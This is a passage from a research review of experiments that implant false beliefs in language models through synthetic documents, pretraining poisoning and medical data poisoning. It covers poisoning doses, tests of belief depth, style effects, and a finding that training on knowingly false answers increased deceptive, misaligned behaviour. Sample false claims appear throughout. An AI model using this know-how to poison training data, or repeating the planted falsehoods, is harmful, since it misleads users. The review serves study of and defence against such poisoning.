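The same number of documents can change a model's answers about one claim but not another. Slocum and colleagues tried to predict this from how likely the model found each claim before training. The model's own ratings of the claims, from 1 to 10, predicted it only weakly. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions was a better predictor. On most tests, it accounted for around 60 percent of the variation in belief rates between claims ($r^2$ near 0.6).

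A simple calculation shows why the starting point could matter so much. The log-odds of a claim with probability $p$ are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If training added 4 to the log-odds of every claim, a claim that started at a probability of 0.2 would end at 0.93, while one that started at 0.001 would reach only 0.05. Real training doesn't add a fixed amount, since its updates are larger for improbable words. But an implausible claim also conflicts with more of what the model has learned, which makes it harder to teach.

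The $r^2$ probably overstates how well prior plausibility predicts the effect of training, because it uses the belief rate after training rather than the change in that rate, and the model already leaned towards some of the false claims. For events after the model's training data ended, Slocum and colleagues picked surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which the event never happened, was the more natural guess. Claims like these raise the correlation even if the documents barely changed the model's answers. The sample is also small, with only 24 claims.

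Churina and colleagues found that training shifted their models most on concrete, common facts and less on specialized ones, which seems to be the opposite pattern. The two results may be compatible, because a common fact can also have a plausible substitute. The hockey question was among the most vulnerable in most of their runs, and its false answer, "ball," is a very likely word for something that players hit. But they didn't measure how probable each false answer was before training, so the results are hard to reconcile in detail.

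Sun and colleagues found that improbable words spread more widely after training. An implausible claim may therefore change more of a model's unrelated answers, even if it is harder to implant as a belief.

### Small shares of a large training set

Most web text has nothing to do with any particular false claim. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a large open collection of pretraining text. In one experiment, 0.1 percent of the tokens came from invented conversations about 100 comparisons, 50 between products and 50 factual. The assistant in these conversations always favored the same side of a given comparison, and it got every factual one wrong.

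The effect was still measurable after the models were further trained to be helpful and harmless assistants. Texas is much larger than California, but when asked whether it is larger, the largest model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about one million for each of the 100 comparisons if spread evenly. That is at the bottom of the range that Slocum and colleagues found. But each comparison made up only 0.001 percent of the training text, while the synthetic documents in Slocum and colleagues' study made up half. This suggests that a large amount of unrelated text may give little protection. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because the models, claims and tests all differed. The false conversations were also repetitive, with only 40 training questions for each comparison, and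 they resembled the test questions.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions in the study rose by 4.8 percent when false text made up 0.001 percent of the training data. The review doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and a relative increase from a low starting rate would be a much smaller effect.

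The prompts in that test were adversarial, so the increase may not apply to ordinary patients' questions. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. According to the same review, Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checked the models' output against a structured database of biomedical knowledge. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful responses, and 81.3 percent of the responses it flagged were harmful.

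A benchmark can miss a false belief because it may contain no question on the subject. Churina and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, compiled by Lin, Hilton and Evans. The model with 3 billion weights scored 24.2 percent before training. Afterwards it averaged between 23.6 and 25.5 percent, even in the runs where it gave false answers to more than half of the questions about the 52 facts.

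A lower benchmark score can be equally misleading. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the same model fell from 52.9 percent to averages between 36.7 and 40.8 percent. Churina and colleagues attribute this drop to the false text, but it was more likely caused by prolonged training on short, repetitive passages about a few facts, whether true or false. In their truthful control, which trained for the same time on passages without false answers, the score fell about as much, by 15 to 17 points.

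Small amounts of false text don't always teach a model false claims. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned compact medical models on small sets of examples and found this ineffective for overwriting medical facts. False reasoning in the examples did lower accuracy on the targeted subject, but a model can become less accurate without learning any particular false claim.

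### Why the doses have no common scale

The table puts the experiments side by side. Some of the amounts per claim are estimates from the totals, assuming an even spread.

| Experiment | False text | Other text in training | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | About 90 to 900 short passages per fact | True passages on the same facts, or none | False answers to questions |
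| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 documents on one claim | As many ordinary web pages | Answers that agree with the claim |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 million tokens per comparison | Nearly 100 billion tokens of ordinary text | Preference for the chosen answer |
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% of the training data | The rest of a popular dataset | Harmful medical completions |

The amount of text that a percentage represents depends on the size of the training set. In a set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 percent is a million tokens, or 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. In a set of 10 trillion tokens, it is 100 million tokens, or 200,000 documents of that length. In the synthetic document experiments, belief emerged at 1 to 5 million tokens, which would be at most 0.00005 percent of 10 trillion.

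Neither the count nor the share of false text is enough on its own. In the synthetic document procedure, half of the documents are about the claim whether there are 2,000 of them or 40,000, and belief rises with the number. In the experiment on 52 facts, the total number of passages stays roughly constant, and belief rises with the false share. A measure of dose would need to include both, along with how many true statements on the same subject the model sees.

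The effect of the other text also depends on what it is about. A page that gives the usual baking temperature for cakes, 350°F, contradicts the false claim that they bake at 450°F, while a page that doesn't mention baking gives the model no reason to doubt it. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how well a model with 8 billion weights remembered the unusual words in a false paragraph while it trained on unrelated questions and answers. One such paragraph in every 1,200 batches was enough for perfect recall of those words. The model also remembered some of them 10,000 steps after it last saw the text, even when it had seen only ten versions. This is evidence that unrelated text erases a memory slowly, but a test of whether a model recalls words is much easier to pass than a test of whether it believes a claim.

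The effect of false text also depends on when the model sees it. In most fine-tuning experiments, the false text is the last thing the model learns before the test. In their pretraining experiment, Zhang and colleagues scattered it at random through the data, then trained the models further as assistants. An effect that remains after this later training is more likely to last in a finished product than one measured immediately after fine-tuning.

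Finally, the same passage can change a model by different amounts depending on the learning rate, a number that scales each adjustment. In its simplest form, a training step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta g$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling $\eta$ doubles the change from that step. Churina and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0001 in their main runs, while Sun, Miller and colleagues used a constant 0.00005 for most of theirs. Batch size and the choice between full training and an adapter affect the result as well, so even equal learning rates wouldn't make the two doses equal.

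Of these settings, pretraining with 0.1 percent false text most resembles training on ordinary noisy web data, because the false claims are mixed into a large, varied collection that also contains the truth. The medical study appears to share this feature. But in both cases the researchers inserted the falsehoods deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu used real misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, so their false text is more natural, but they didn't mix it into a pretraining collection of comparable size.

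One million tokens on a single claim is about 2,000 pages of 500 tokens each, all giving the same answer. A popular health myth could easily appear on that many pages. An obscure claim, such as the one about fennel, probably wouldn't unless someone produced the pages on purpose or many websites copied the same article.

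## Does the model take in the claim or only repeat the wording?

If a model answers that fennel sharpens night vision, it may have taken in the claim, or it may only have learned to finish a familiar sentence. Experiments that use more than direct questions have found both, sometimes in the same model.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues judged the depth of an implanted belief by three properties:

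- **Generality:** the model uses the claim where nobody has mentioned it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The answer depends on how long ovens last, and so on how hot they run.
- **Robustness:** the claim survives a challenge. In one test, the model answers an ordinary question about the claim after a warning that begins "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to rely on common sense.
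- **Internal representation:** the model's internal activity treats the claim like a true one. A typical test question asks whether gravity follows an inverse square law or an inverse cube law. The researchers fill in each answer in turn and record the model's activity at the end.

To interpret that activity, they used a probe, a small classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. In its simplest form it computes

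$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a)$$

where $a$ is the model's activity as a list of numbers, $w$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary facts, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a claim as believed only if the probe rated the false version true and the true version false.

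### From plausible events to the law of gravity

The 24 false claims fell into four classes, based on how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned. The table gives the results for models trained on synthetic documents. Its last column shows results from a stricter probe, which the researchers trained to catch implanted falsehoods.

| Class | Example | Used in related tasks | Survives challenges | Escapes the stricter probe |
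|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | All |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Usually | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Usually | None |
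| Claims that contradict basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | None |

For most claims, the models learned more than the wording. They had trained on English documents, yet they agreed with the false claims as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as when they were in English.

But a model that uses a claim in related tasks may not believe it. Slocum and colleagues also put each false claim in the original model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a finished model. This model used the claims in related tasks too, but often dropped them when challenged. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when they had rejected it. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the prompted model answered that voters had defeated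 the amendment. The model trained on documents answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent, and described the abortion ban that supposedly followed.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens barely changed its belief rate, and the model changed its position on a claim partway through in at most about a tenth of cases.

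Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Models also did poorly on these beliefs when they had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds, shown side by side. A model can evidently learn to apply a claim in one setting and still reject it in another.

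In another experiment, each training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the claims that contradicted basic knowledge, even though the model could recognize the documents as false when asked. An explicit statement that a document is false is a much stronger signal than the document's style. If such a statement has little effect during training, subtler signs of reliability seem unlikely to have much effect either, at least when the claim is plausible.

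The result was different when the researchers trained the model on conversations with instructions to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

### Varied documents spread a belief further

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the documents matters. They kept the total at 40,000 and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of a single description of the false world, and the most varied contained many different kinds of document about it.

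Varying the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of generality, so an experiment with only direct questions would have missed the main effect. A recipe, a safety manual and an oven repair guide each use the baking temperature for a different purpose, which may give the model more ways to connect it with other knowledge. Or, more simply, varied documents may state more of the claim's consequences outright, including some that the tests cover.

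If the result carries over to the web, a myth that people mention in recipes, news items and forum advice should affect a wider range of a model's answers than a myth that appears in one article copied onto many sites. Asking the model only whether the myth is true might not reveal the difference.

### False capitals in a guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu used training text closer to the paraphrases. It had short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", typically 1,000 per country in the main experiment. They then tested whether the false capitals affected decisions in a game that never appeared in training.

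Each board in the game has eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program asks the trained model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of answers that would be correct if it were the capital, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. The program is fixed, so its choice depends only on those answers.

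The table shows four of the eight models they tested, each alongside its matched truthful control.

| Model | Prefers false capital in direct test (%) | False choice in game, control (%) | False choice in game, false training (%) | Correct choice, control (%) | Correct choice, false training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
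| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Across all eight models, the false capital beat the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls.

Some of this gap comes from the design of the game. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer never changes the result. Berlin beats Paris only if the model's answers favor Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two with a tie-break. But a large part of the gap appeared before this error correction had any effect. The smallest model preferred the false capital in every direct test and in 94.5 percent of choices among eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it gave the answer that fit the false one only 42.4 percent of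 the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for models trained on the truth.

The direct tests asked the model to complete statements much like those in training, while the game asked about the same fact in a new form. This suggests that the models had mostly learned to finish a sentence. The two smallest models also saw 465 true statements about each country during the false training, which may also help explain the difference in results. But in single runs without those statements, switches from the true capital to the false one exceeded the normal disagreement between truthful models by only 4.2 and 1.5 points.

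A correct direct answer could also hide the effect of the training. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one came from those 15 cases. The true capital's average lead in them had fallen from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, so the model still passed the direct test but was close to changing its answer.

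Training on the false claim also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while choices that matched the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, its answers as a whole may be closest to the pattern for Madrid.

### Real posts about the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people over bushfire offenses, including charges against 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. People on Facebook misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers added 100 passages from such posts to the training text of a small Qwen2.5 model, and these passages made up 1.76 percent of the tokens. They trained control models on corrected versions of the posts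 or on neutral text.

Each model then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and three training runs per condition gave 36 answers per condition. Fifteen answers from models trained on the false posts stated as fact that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to requests that didn't mention arson. The count for the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across runs.

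Only seven of the 15 answers gave 183 as the number of arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

In the original posts, the inflated number and the false legal wording came together. Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages to separate them. Some gave the number as 24 and others as 183, and each number appeared with either "charges" or "arrests for arson". There were 12 answers for each combination:

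| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests (%) | Answers giving 183 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people, arrests | 58.3 | 0 |
| 183 people, charges | 0 | 41.7 |
| 183 people, arrests | 66.7 | 41.7 |

Models learned the false story from the arrest wording, even when the correct number appeared with it, but did not learn it at all from the inflated number. They could learn either the story or the number without the other.

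The models also gave the exact number less often as training on the original posts continued. When asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in only 3 at the end. Their answers were still far too high. When the researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Wrong outcomes also rose from 55 to 68 in the models trained on neutral text, which often guessed 133, so some of the error did not come from the posts.

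Tian and Rizoiu compare this to the way people remember the gist of a story after forgetting its details. The comparison may overstate what the models learned, because "arrests for arson" is a short, recurring phrase that a small model could attach to the topic of bushfires without learning much of a story. Neither the number nor the arrest wording made the models more likely to base recommendations on the false claim. Even after training on true passages with the correct number and wording, the models gave a fully accurate statement in only 1 of 12 answers.

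### What later correction repaired

After a model learns a false claim, more ordinary training can make it give the false answer more often. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after further training on text that left out the countries in the false claims.

Training on the true statements quickly restored correct answers in direct tests, but the model sometimes did very poorly in the game. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights had first trained on data in which false statements replaced all the true ones. After correction, it preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct tests but scored 10.8 percent in the game, where random choice would score 12.5 percent. A copy that had trained on the truth from the start and then received the same correction scored 88.4 percent.

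The falsely trained models seem to have lost the ability to answer this type of question when they were corrected. Before the correction, they had scored between 81.1 and 93.5 percent in the game. Afterwards, they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, which suggests that a surviving false belief wasn't the problem. The truthful copies kept the ability, so the earlier false training must have made the other models vulnerable in some way that the experiment didn't identify.

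The damage was much smaller when the original training kept the true statements alongside the false ones. Accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent during correction. The corrected models still showed traces of the false training. When instructed to use the false capital, they did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models never trained on the false statements. Since the web usually contains both versions of a disputed claim, this experiment is probably the better guide to correcting a model trained on web text.

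A correction in the prompt can also keep a false claim out of the answer. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct legal distinctions with the question, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false bushfire posts included the claim of arson arrests. The correction changed the answers, but this doesn't show that the models lost the false association.

### How one false belief affects others

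If a model takes in a claim, its other beliefs should change to fit. Someone who learns that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 should think it a little more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. In a small experiment on two Llama 3 models, probes tracked this kind of change after training on synthetic documents about three implausible claims.

The effect on related statements varied by claim and by model. One claim was that the answers to mathematical expressions depend on where you are. In the model with 8 billion weights, the probe's score for this claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The average score for related statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and the average for their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28. In the same model, the score for false baking advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but scores for related statements barely changed. In the model with 3 billion weights,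 the baking advice did affect scores for related statements, but scores for unrelated statements also tended to change.

Training on the false claims also narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for obviously true and obviously false statements. In the larger model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject or format could explain much of the effect, though learning one falsehood might also weaken a model's general ability to tell true from false. The probe may also be unreliable, since it gave the dwarf planet claim a score of at least 0.85 before any training on the false claims.

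Tian and Rizoiu found that the form of a question can determine whether a false belief affects a related answer. One model trained on false capitals correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso, but when asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital, models of this size gave the answer for the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and only once when they didn't. Writing down the false capital seems to have led the models to use it in reasoning where they otherwise wouldn't have. Only four of these questions passed all the researchers' checks that the model knew the relevant facts, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

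### Asserting a claim without believing it

A model may also learn to assert a claim that it still represents as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that this can accompany worse behavior on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, ranging from small slips to nonsense, then asked it open-ended questions about other subjects. The share of misaligned answers, meaning those that showed harmful or deceptive tendencies, rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the worst.

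Few developers would train a model on nonsense, so the researchers next changed one fact at a time. They used 12 facts that the model could already state correctly, such as the result of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each fact, a language model wrote answers to the same set of questions under different instructions. For the truthful dataset, the researchers gave the writing model the correct result. For the "instructed-false" dataset, they told it to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to say that this was false. For the "immersive-false" dataset, they described a world in which Remain had won and told it that this was true. They removed all the instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

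Models trained on the truthful answers behaved about as well as the original model. Those trained on the instructed-false answers all asserted the false fact, but they differed in how far they still represented the true one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured this with a truth probe:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the probe's average scores for the true and false versions of the fact, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. A large $m$ means the probe still scores the true version higher, even though the model's output contains the false one.

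The larger this margin was, the more misaligned the model became. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. A false claim about Pluto was the one clear exception. The researchers think the misbehavior is caused by the inconsistency between the answers a model gives and what it represents as true. A model that repeatedly gives answers it represents as false might, in effect, be learning to be dishonest.

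The correlation alone is weak evidence for this because it rests on only a dozen facts, which differed in many other ways. For example, an absurd claim is hard to believe, but it is also a strange thing for a helpful assistant to say. The comparison between the two false datasets is better evidence because it keeps the fact the same. The immersive-false answers led to deeper belief and less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But the wording also differed enough that a simple word-counting classifier could tell the two kinds of answers apart 89 percent of the time, so something in the text other than its effect on belief might have mattered.

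False articles on the web usually present their claims as part of a coherent account, much like the immersive-false answers. Such text may be more likely to mislead a model than to make it knowingly assert falsehoods. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, not on articles or other documents.

### What each kind of test can establish

Direct questions show what a user is likely to be told, but the results depend on how researchers score the answers. In another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, a Llama model asserted a false capital in 17 replies. In ten of those cases, it had assigned the true capital a higher probability than the false one when the researchers compared the two. Comparing a true answer with a false one, as Churina and colleagues do with $\Delta$, can therefore miss false claims that the model would write.

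Tests that require a model to use the claim in a new task can rule out simple sentence completion, but the model may still be acting as if the claim were true, since models with the claim in their system prompt often pass. Failure is also hard to interpret without a matched control model trained on true claims. After training on true capitals, one Llama model answered every direct question correctly but gave an invalid reply to all 768 requests to choose between options A and B. Without that control, a similar failure after training on false capitals could have looked like an effect of the false claims.

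Challenging a model is better at exposing pretense, but it also measures how easily the model gives way to new information. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return a detailed account of the truth, many of their trained models abandoned the implanted claim. The original model gave way to a similar extent when the search returned a detailed false account. A more revealing test put models in situations where repeating the false claim would cause real harm. For subtle technical claims and claims about events from before the training data ended, the trained models kept to the false claim much more often than a model instructed to pretend it was true.

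Probes don't rely on the model's written answers, but they can pick up differences unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe that could detect implanted falsehoods responded partly to whether something sounded normal or surprising. Their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected a side effect of the documents' style, even where the model believed the claim.

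Different measures of belief can also give conflicting results for the same model. In the experiments on wrong answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training made the probe's results for false answers more like its results for true ones. But when the model had to choose from a list, it still gave the correct answer a higher probability.

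## Does a formal or scientific style make a claim stick better?

Most experiments with false text mix several writing styles in one training set, so they can't show whether models learn a claim better from an abstract than from a forum post. Two studies deliberately varied the style. Li and colleagues found a moderate advantage for formal text over casual text. Slocum and colleagues varied how credible their documents' sources were and saw no clear difference, although replacing technical language with plain language weakened belief on some tests.

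### Two versions of the same life

In the first direct test of style, Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then gave each person a second set of attributes that conflicted with the first on every point. Biographies in one style, such as that of a newspaper, used the first set, and biographies in another, such as that of a novel, used the second.

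The researchers wrote 50 templates for each register with help from GPT-4, leaving blanks for the name and the attributes. Each person had five biographies in each of the two competing registers. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, for five passes over all the biographies, so the model saw each version of a person's attributes 25 times. Since the two versions were equally common and the attributes were random, a model that ignored style should have had no overall preference between them.

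To test the model, they filled in short, plain sentences such as "[name] was born at [place]" with each version in turn and compared the probabilities. The preference score for register A over register B is the percentage of comparisons that A's version wins:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[p(s_A^i) > p(s_B^i)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $s_A^i$ and $s_B^i$ are the two versions of test sentence $i$. A score of 50 means no preference. The table gives the score for the first style in each pair. Its last two columns split the result for plain test sentences into birth dates and the average of the other four attributes.

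| Styles compared | Plain test sentences | Novel-style test sentences | Birth dates | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 64.8 | 80.1 | 59.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 56.5 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
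| Social media over novel | 50.2 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5 | – | 74.5 | 55.7 |

Both formal styles beat both casual ones, with almost no preference within either group. Scientific reports did not beat newspapers, which suggests that scientific wording has no special effect, but this is a weak test because a biography has little room for technical language. In another experiment, each of ten styles gave its own version of every person's life, and the model most often preferred formal styles such as textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia.

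The preference is moderate. Even in the most lopsided pairing, the novel's version won 36 percent of the time. If the gap in log-probability between the two versions follows a bell curve across facts, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is $100\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 63.9 then means that the average advantage of newspaper style was about $0.36\sigma$, or roughly a third of the standard deviation between facts. Casual text can implant claims too, as the Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires did.

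### How steady the preference is

Birth dates account for much of the effect. Scientific reports beat social media posts 76 percent of the time on birth dates, but only 55 percent on the other attributes. If there was one comparison per person for each attribute, a model with no preference would score between about 47 and 53 percent on a single attribute in 95 percent of tests. Some scores are inside that range or barely above it, such as 52.5 percent for employers when newspapers competed with social media. Li and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

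It isn't clear why style mattered so much for dates. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) found that fine-tuned models have more trouble retaining numbers than other kinds of information. If a model has only partly learned a date, a slight advantage from style might decide the comparison, but this is conjecture.

A model trained on newspaper text might also do better because the test sentences sound more like a newspaper than a novel. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more florid test sentences, such as one about a person born "under the bright sky of" a city. The average scores barely changed, and most rose slightly in favor of the formal styles.

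The scores for single attributes changed much more. In the comparison between newspapers and novels, the newspaper's score fell from 80.1 to 57.0 on birth dates and rose from 63.7 to 83.5 on majors. Results for any one attribute therefore depend heavily on the test sentence's wording, even when the average doesn't.

The florid sentences may also be a poor imitation of the novel style. In one, a person "embarked on a journey of knowledge" at a university, which is very close to the sample newspaper biography, where Olivia Hamilton "embarked on a scholarly path". The check makes it less likely that matching wording produced the preference, but doesn't rule it out.

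Other models had the same preference to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B, an English model from the research group EleutherAI, favored newspaper style over social media style 77.3 percent of the time. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the biographies did so 57.2 and 60.1 percent of the time. Pythia-6.9B had the strongest preference for newspaper style but the weakest for correct spelling, at 53.3 percent, which a single general sense of quality would not easily explain. The preference for newspaper style over social media style was stronger in larger Pythia models.

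### What the biographies leave open

Neither version of a biography was false. The model had learned nothing about Olivia Hamilton before, so the fact that she came from Nanjing didn't contradict its earlier training. A style that helps a model learn a new fact might do little to help it learn a claim that contradicts what it has already learned, such as a wrong baking temperature.

The main experiment also used conflicting versions of each claim, whereas a false claim on the web may have no competing version in the same training text. Li and colleagues therefore trained separate copies of the model on one style each, with no conflicts. They tested each copy on sets of four sentences, one with the correct attribute and three with random ones. The copies trained on scientific reports and newspaper text learned faster and finished with higher accuracy. Formal style evidently has some advantage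 even without a competing version.

This result could mean that models treat formal text as more reliable, or only that formal text is easier to learn from. The sample biography in the style of a novel begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803" and doesn't name its subject until the end. A model has to link the date to a name that appears only after more decorative wording.

Word order alone can have a large effect on what a model learns. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on statements linking each alias to a person. When the alias came after the person's name, the model did very poorly on questions that used the alias. Li and colleagues' sample newspaper and novel biographies both put the date and place before the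 name, but they don't report balancing word order across the 50 templates for each style. If the novel templates put the name later more often, part of the preference could come from word order rather than from how reliable the style sounds.

### Changing the sources and the vocabulary

Slocum and colleagues used false claims and much longer documents. They wanted to know whether a model learns more from a document that looks trustworthy, as earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested. In that earlier work, each statement about an alias began with a random string of letters. One string always marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training text, and another marked statements that conflicted with it. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned slightly but consistently more from those that began with the reliable string.

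To test whether respectable sources have a similar effect, Slocum and colleagues started from their finished synthetic documents and had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite them with as few other changes as possible. They made four versions:

- One replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- One replaced them with believable fictional ones.
- One removed all affiliations and other markers of credibility.
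- One replaced technical language with plain language.

The first three versions, with real experts, invented experts and no experts, had about the same effect on belief. The plain-language version produced lower belief on some tests, most clearly when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

Slocum and colleagues caution that the plain-language rewrite changed more than the style. Replacing one name with another is a small edit, but removing technical terms affects whole sentences, and the rewritten documents often looked more generic. The researchers couldn't determine which of these changes lowered belief in the claims.

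Replacing technical words with plain ones often makes a claim less specific. The abstract about fennel seed uses the term "low-light visual acuity", while a plain version might use "better eyesight at night", which could mean sharper vision, faster adjustment to the dark or less trouble with glare. If a model trained on the plain version does worse on a detailed test, the cause may be the vaguer claim rather than the informal style.

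The realism of the documents mattered much less than their directness and consistency. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues took documents with leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and revised them to look more realistic, which had only a small effect on belief. This result may still be consistent with the preference for correct spelling in the biographies, because misspellings change the tokens around the facts and may make the facts harder to learn, while a placeholder leaves the claim intact.

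Synthetic documents taught models false claims better than plain explanatory passages about the same claim, even when the total length was the same. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents if the model trained on both sides of the conversation. So the false claims did not need to appear in an article or report, but this does not compare formal text with casual text, because the conversations could also sound formal. In a sample conversation about cakes, the assistant calls 450°F "an established technical protocol" and recommends a professional baking textbook.

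### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly changed different things. Li and colleagues compared registers, while three of the four rewrites by Slocum and colleagues changed only source markers. The fourth, a plain-language rewrite, changed register and lowered belief on some tests, as we would expect from the biography experiment. This difference in what they changed is the best-supported explanation, but it depends on a single rewrite that also changed the content.

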